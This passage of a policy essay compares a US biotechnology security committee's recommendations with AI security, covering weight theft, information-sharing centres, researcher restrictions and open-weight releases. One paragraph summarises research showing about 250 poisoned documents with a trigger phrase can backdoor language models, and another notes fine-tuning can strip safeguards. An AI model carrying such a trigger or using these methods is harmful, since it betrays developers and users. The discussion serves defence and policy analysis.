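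Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that no company can make theft by a superpower impossible. But imperfect protection can still be worthwhile, because model weights lose value over time. Suppose a model's weights take up four terabytes, and the developer lets only 10 gigabytes of data a day leave the servers that store them. A thief using the whole allowance would need 400 days to copy the weights, and by then the model would be well out of date. An intruder might find a way around the limit, but that takes more work and creates more chances of discovery. The limit would not protect an algorithmic secret short enough to send in an email.

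Gekker and colleagues' experts also seem to doubt that technical protection is enough, since they ranked a national deterrence strategy first. Its aim would be to make the consequences of theft serious enough that states attempt it less often. That requires the United States to know who carried out a theft, or at least to convince likely culprits that it would find out.

### Databases and training data

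In Recommendation 7, the committee asked the agencies that fund science to pay for correcting and modernising biological databases to keep them reliable. Many publicly funded researchers must deposit their data, so the databases grow quickly and fill with duplicates, mistakes and contradictory entries. The committee anticipated the objection that the spending would take money from new research and called that view "myopic", because a good database saves other researchers from collecting the same data again.

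The Commission went further in 2025 and called for the government to treat biological data as a strategic resource. It asked Congress to have the Department of Energy build a "Web of Biological Data", a single point of access to high-quality data for researchers. It also asked Congress to ensure that China cannot obtain sensitive American biological data in bulk.

Holko and colleagues write that two sections of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 set up promising pilot programmes for biological data but do not set binding standards. They want NIST and the White House science office to write common rules for describing data, recording its origin and protecting it. Researchers would have to follow these rules to receive federal money.

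Better organisation also creates a security problem, because a single large collection is a more attractive target than many small ones. Holko and colleagues propose that approved users send their programs to the data and receive only the results. This makes it harder to copy the whole collection, although a badly designed program could still reveal private details in its results.

AI developers have to protect training data from both theft, as the break-in at Mercor showed, and tampering. In a poisoning attack, someone adds material to the training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. The model may behave normally until its input contains a particular word or phrase.

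An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to poison a language model. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean data. Gibberish is a harmless test case, and the result may not hold for more complicated behaviour or much larger models.

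The damage from poisoned training data is harder to repair than an error in a biological database. If a curator corrects a wrong gene sequence, later users get the right one. Correcting a training set does not fix a model already trained on it. The developer may have to go back to a version saved before the bad data came in, or train again. Gekker and colleagues therefore want systems that verify data throughout training without noticeably slowing it. Such systems could show that nobody had altered the data since the developer collected it, but not that it was free of poisoning before then, which matters when much of it comes from the open internet.

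### Sharing warnings

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) lets companies in one sector exchange warnings about cyberattacks. If one member finds an intruder, the ISAC can tell the others what to look for without identifying the company. This helps most when the same attackers go after many companies in turn.

The existing centres did not fit biotechnology well, because most follow established sectors such as finance, energy and health care. A company that makes industrial enzymes in tanks of engineered yeast belongs to none of these, though it may use the same laboratory equipment as a drug company. The committee recommended that organisations join any relevant centres or consider starting a new one, and that CISA bring the organisations together to discuss it. It also suggested that such a group might look after shared open-source software, since anyone able to change a widely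 used program could plant a flaw in many laboratories at once.

This recommendation produced the closest match, a nonprofit called BIO-ISAC that began work in 2021 as an information-sharing centre for the bioeconomy. That November, it warned that malware it called Tardigrade had infected two biomanufacturing sites. BIO-ISAC described the malware as unusually sophisticated, but other researchers identified the sample as Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that many criminals use. The warning still gave companies something to look for, but the dispute shows why a new centre needs strong technical staff as well as members.

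In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security. In early 2026 Gekker and colleagues still treated it as something yet to be set up, and their experts ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, does some of this work, but not every relevant company belongs to it and its security work lacks depth. A full centre would have to persuade fierce competitors to admit their failures to one another. The companies would also want assurance that sharing would not expose them to lawsuits or break competition law.

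The government has since started several related efforts:

- In July 2026 the White House announced a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).
- In October the Super Intelligence Force gave Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the job of building a system through which AI developers warn the government of breaches and other incidents.
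- On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

None of these is quite what Gekker and colleagues proposed. A list of software flaws is useful to a power company, but an AI developer cannot learn from it how a spy approached a competitor's staff. Reports to the government help other developers only if officials pass the lessons on.

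CISA, which the committee wanted as the convener for biotechnology, is not on the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' view that this could make it harder to work with the operators of critical infrastructure. The legal basis for sharing information about threats is also uncertain, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share it, was close to expiring in November 2026.

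### Measuring whether protection works

It is hard to tell whether any of these measures has reduced losses. A simple comparison needs a count of thefts before and after, and the committee's timeline of hacking incidents is too weak to supply the earlier count. Even if later figures existed, they would be hard to interpret, because a company that improves its monitoring will probably discover more thefts at first. The number of counterintelligence staff at Anthropic reflects how seriously the company takes the threat, but it does not measure how many thefts they have prevented.

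Tests can provide some evidence sooner. A developer can hire specialists to try to steal its weights, add a new protection, and see how much more time and money the next attempt takes. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' paper ranked specifications for such tests second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, but testing is still a better measure than counting the thefts that companies notice and choose to disclose.

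## What restricting people, research and data costs

Protective measures have drawbacks, and their benefits are uncertain. The committee thought that restrictions on foreign researchers, in particular, might damage American biotechnology more than leaks would. It cited Charles Vest, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who told Congress in 2013 that it was far more important to "keep filling our bucket" than to "obsessively plug leaks".

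The committee attributed the American lead to public money for basic research, open publication, and scientists from all over the world. In 2015, 46.9 percent of PhD-level workers in the biological, agricultural and environmental sciences were foreign-born, according to the National Academies. Biotechnology companies cluster around San Francisco and Boston, even though anyone can read published results, because people who work near leading laboratories pick up skills that papers do not convey. Foreign researchers who go home take some knowledge with them, but they have also contributed to American projects before leaving. If security rules drive such researchers away, the country loses part of the lead that the rules are supposed to protect.

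In Recommendation 4, the committee asked the U.S. government to prioritize basic research in biology, engineering and computing, and training at every level. It thought that keeping the country's lead would probably require returning to the investment levels of the 1990s and early 2000s. In Recommendation 4-1, it asked the government to keep attracting foreign scientists, while accepting that open research also benefits other countries.

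The committee accepted some restrictions but wanted security and science agencies to write them together, with advice from leading scientists who had full access to secret information about the threat. Scientists without that access can only guess at the danger, and security officials may not foresee how a rule will affect a laboratory. The committee also wanted economic agencies involved, and warned that a policy based on security alone could be as one-sided as one that ignored security.

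### Foreign talent programmes and the investigations

American officials worried most about talent programmes, through which foreign governments offer salaries, laboratories and titles to scientists working abroad. China's Thousand Talents Program is the best known. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, wrote to more than 10,000 research institutions to warn them about stolen intellectual property, leaks of confidential grant proposals, and researchers who hid foreign funding. By June 2019 the NIH had notified 61 institutions of apparent violations and referred 16 cases to the health department's inspector general.

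Institutions reacted differently. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston moved to dismiss three researchers, two of whom resigned first. Baylor College of Medicine kept four faculty members and helped them fully disclose their foreign collaborations.

The agencies also disagreed about whether joining a foreign talent programme was itself a problem. In June 2019 the Energy Department banned its employees and contractors, including researchers on its grants, from joining the programmes of countries it considered risky. Michael Lauer, who ran NIH's grants to outside institutions, said that Thousand Talents was not itself a threat and that NIH objected to researchers concealing their participation. A ban is easier to enforce than a disclosure rule, but it also stops harmless collaboration that an agency could allow if it judged each case. Judging each case depends on researchers being honest,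 which some Thousand Talents contracts made difficult by forbidding scientists to report inventions made in China to their American employers.

The committee had little evidence that the investigations were doing harm, beyond warnings from university leaders and reports of unease among researchers of Chinese origin. Later studies measured the effects. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared how output changed after 2018 for 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China and 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. A shock that affected both groups equally would cancel out in this comparison.

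Biomedical publications by the scientists with Chinese collaborators fell by 2.1 percent relative to the other group, and citations to them fell by about 10 percent. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger for Asian scientists. Some of the lost citations may reflect fewer readers in China rather than worse research. But the decline was also larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese collaboration, which suggests the investigations had a real effect.

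Scientists who had at least three papers with Chinese co-authors went on to receive 17.5 percent less federal research money a year than similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were elsewhere. This estimate comes from Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, which matched 6,926 scientists in the first group with 13,685 in the second. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the second. Scientists who changed topics generally lost less money, but this did not help those of Asian descent, those early in their careers, or those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology.

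*Reverse Brain Drain*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, reports that 900 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. Two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China. Departures rose by 75 percent after the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2018. However, *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the research behind the brief, found that returns to China had been rising steadily before 2018, as China offered scientists more money and prestige. The initiative's investigations therefore probably account for only part of the increase.

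Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Xie and colleagues warn that the survey probably exaggerates the harm, and the respondents were not a random sample. People who think about leaving also may not leave. Still, NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

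None of these studies estimates how much theft the investigations prevented, so they cannot show that the investigations did more harm than good. But they found that the harm extended well beyond the suspects. NIH's investigations had involved 214 known scientists by July 2021, and Jia and colleagues' data include more than 160 times as many scientists with Chinese collaborators.

### Trying the argument on AI

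American AI research also depends heavily on foreigners. Roughly two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes in the United States are international, according to *Beyond Ethics* (2025), a paper on medical AI. It also reports that 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States. Many of them move abroad, and the United States attracts the largest share of elite researchers, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). The supply may be shrinking. In August 2025, 19 percent fewer international students arrived in the United States than a year earlier, and arrivals from India fell by 44 percent.

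Some researchers do leave the United States. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and became head of an AI institute at Peking University. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, traced the later publications of people who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States and found that about 25 percent had left within 15 years. The share was between 20 and 30 percent for AI and below 20 percent for biotechnology.

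They then counted patent citations to the departed scientists' work by the patent owner's country. American patent owners made about 70 percent of the citations to research published before a scientist left and 50 percent of those to research published afterwards. The new home country's share rose from 2 to 10 percent. The United States loses something when a scientist leaves, but its companies still make more use of the later work than companies in the scientist's new country do. This is good evidence for Vest's view of published science, but weaker evidence about AI developers' secrets, which do not appear in papers and which a rival is unlikely to cite in a patent.

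The effect of a leak depends heavily on what is leaked. Suppose an American developer is 12 months ahead of a foreign rival and both progress at the same speed. A departing employee might bring the rival know-how that saves it three months of work, or a thief might bring it the weights of the developer's current model.

| Months after the loss | Lead if know-how leaks (months) | Lead if the current model leaks (months) |
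|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 24 | 9 | 12 |

The stolen model does not improve, so the developer rebuilds its lead month by month through new work. After a year, the rival's own research has caught up with the stolen copy, which no longer gives it an advantage. The leaked know-how does less damage at first, but the rival keeps the three months it gained. The developer can recover them only by working faster than the rival. If it did 15 months' worth of the rival's work every 12 months, recovering them would take one year.

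If the developer had prevented the leak of know-how by refusing to hire foreign researchers, and this had slowed its work by 10 percent, it would have lost 1.2 months of its lead every year. After two and a half years, it would have lost three months, as much as it lost through the leak. This calculation illustrates Vest's argument, which fails if leaks are frequent, because a developer with a leak every year would lose three months a year, more than it would lose by restricting hiring.

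The table understates how hard it is to recover from the theft of weights. The rival might train the stolen model further or use it to speed up its own research, and then the developer's lead would return more slowly or not at all. The rival would also have a leading model for months, and if it used the model for cyberattacks, a better American model the following year would not undo the damage.

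Preventing theft of weights is also less disruptive than restricting people and research. Very few employees need to copy the whole file, so a developer can guard it closely without changing whom it hires or what it publishes, although strict security will slow down some of the people who work with the model. Restrictions on hiring and publication affect everyone, and they cut off knowledge coming in as well as going out. American developers recruit from their rivals too. China produced nearly 36 percent of the world's AI publications in 2025, up from less than 5 percent in 2000, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), so American researchers would lose a lot if both countries published less. Vest's argument is a good reason to keep recruiting abroad and publishing research, but not to leave weights unguarded,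 because a developer gains no knowledge in return when its file is stolen.

### Unequal access to data and models

Openness is harder to defend when other countries don't reciprocate. American agencies publish much of the genetic data they fund. China lets foreigners study its people's genetic material only with a Chinese partner and official approval, and Russia restricts the export of human tissue. The committee feared that a foreign company able to combine its own country's data with American data would find the causes of diseases first and patent the treatments.

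"Safeguarding the Bioeconomy" did not conclude that the United States should close its databases. American patients would benefit if a foreign company developed a safe drug sooner. American data may also be worth more per patient, because the population is more diverse. The longer-term danger was that if American manufacturers went out of business, foreign suppliers could raise their prices or use the dependence for political pressure.

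The committee's remedy, Recommendation 9, was for the government to work with other countries, through bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), on growth, common rules and a "level playing field". This can be slow. The United States complained to the WTO in 2003 about Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops and won in 2006, but several European countries were still resisting when the committee wrote.

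The imbalance is reversed for AI models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, while the leading American models are closed. American companies can download, study and build on Chinese models for free, but Chinese developers cannot do the same with the leading American models, which is one reason to distil them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated in February that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

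*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the Chinese government might restrict future model releases to protect its national interests. It could not recall models people have already downloaded, but American companies that rely on new versions would have to find another supplier.

### Whether to publish weights

The case for open weights resembles the committee's case for open science. Few universities or small companies can afford to train a leading model, but many can adapt a published one to a minority language or to writing medical notes. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company. Outside researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed. There is little direct evidence of open weights' economic value. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute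 about 2.2 percent of GDP, but that estimate may not apply to AI models.

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that publication is irreversible. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can correct it for every user at once, but nobody can make people update a copy they have downloaded. As with stolen weights, anyone can remove the safeguards through further training, and some users do so by accident while adapting the model for a harmless purpose.

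Özcan and colleagues therefore propose that the results of safety tests should determine how openly a developer releases a model. Most models could still be public. If a model was too dangerous to make public but valuable to science, researchers could apply to download it, much as they apply for access to the medical data in UK Biobank. Others could use it in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. However, each approved download would create another copy that could be stolen.

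They illustrate the need for common standards with two models from 2025. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 closed and warned that it might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is only suggestive, because a model can do well on general benchmarks even if it can provide little information about weapons.

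Supporters of open weights reply that a release should count as dangerous only if it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. This added risk is called marginal risk, and measuring it is a sensible test for a single release. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. If each developer compares its model only with the previous release, every increase may look acceptable. Comparing every release with what was available on a fixed date would avoid this.

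Another reply is that American limits do not bind Chinese developers. This is a strong argument against withholding a model when an equally capable one is already public, but a much weaker one when the model is the first with a dangerous ability, because even a few months' delay gives others time to repair vulnerable software or prepare other defences.

Developers can also make open models safer before publishing them. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against later misuse as adding defences after training, although it may also remove useful knowledge. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them for harmful tasks and found that they did not reach its threshold for high risk. This is the right kind of test for an open model because it anticipates what an attacker would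 do. But attackers can keep trying for years after release, with better methods than the developer had.
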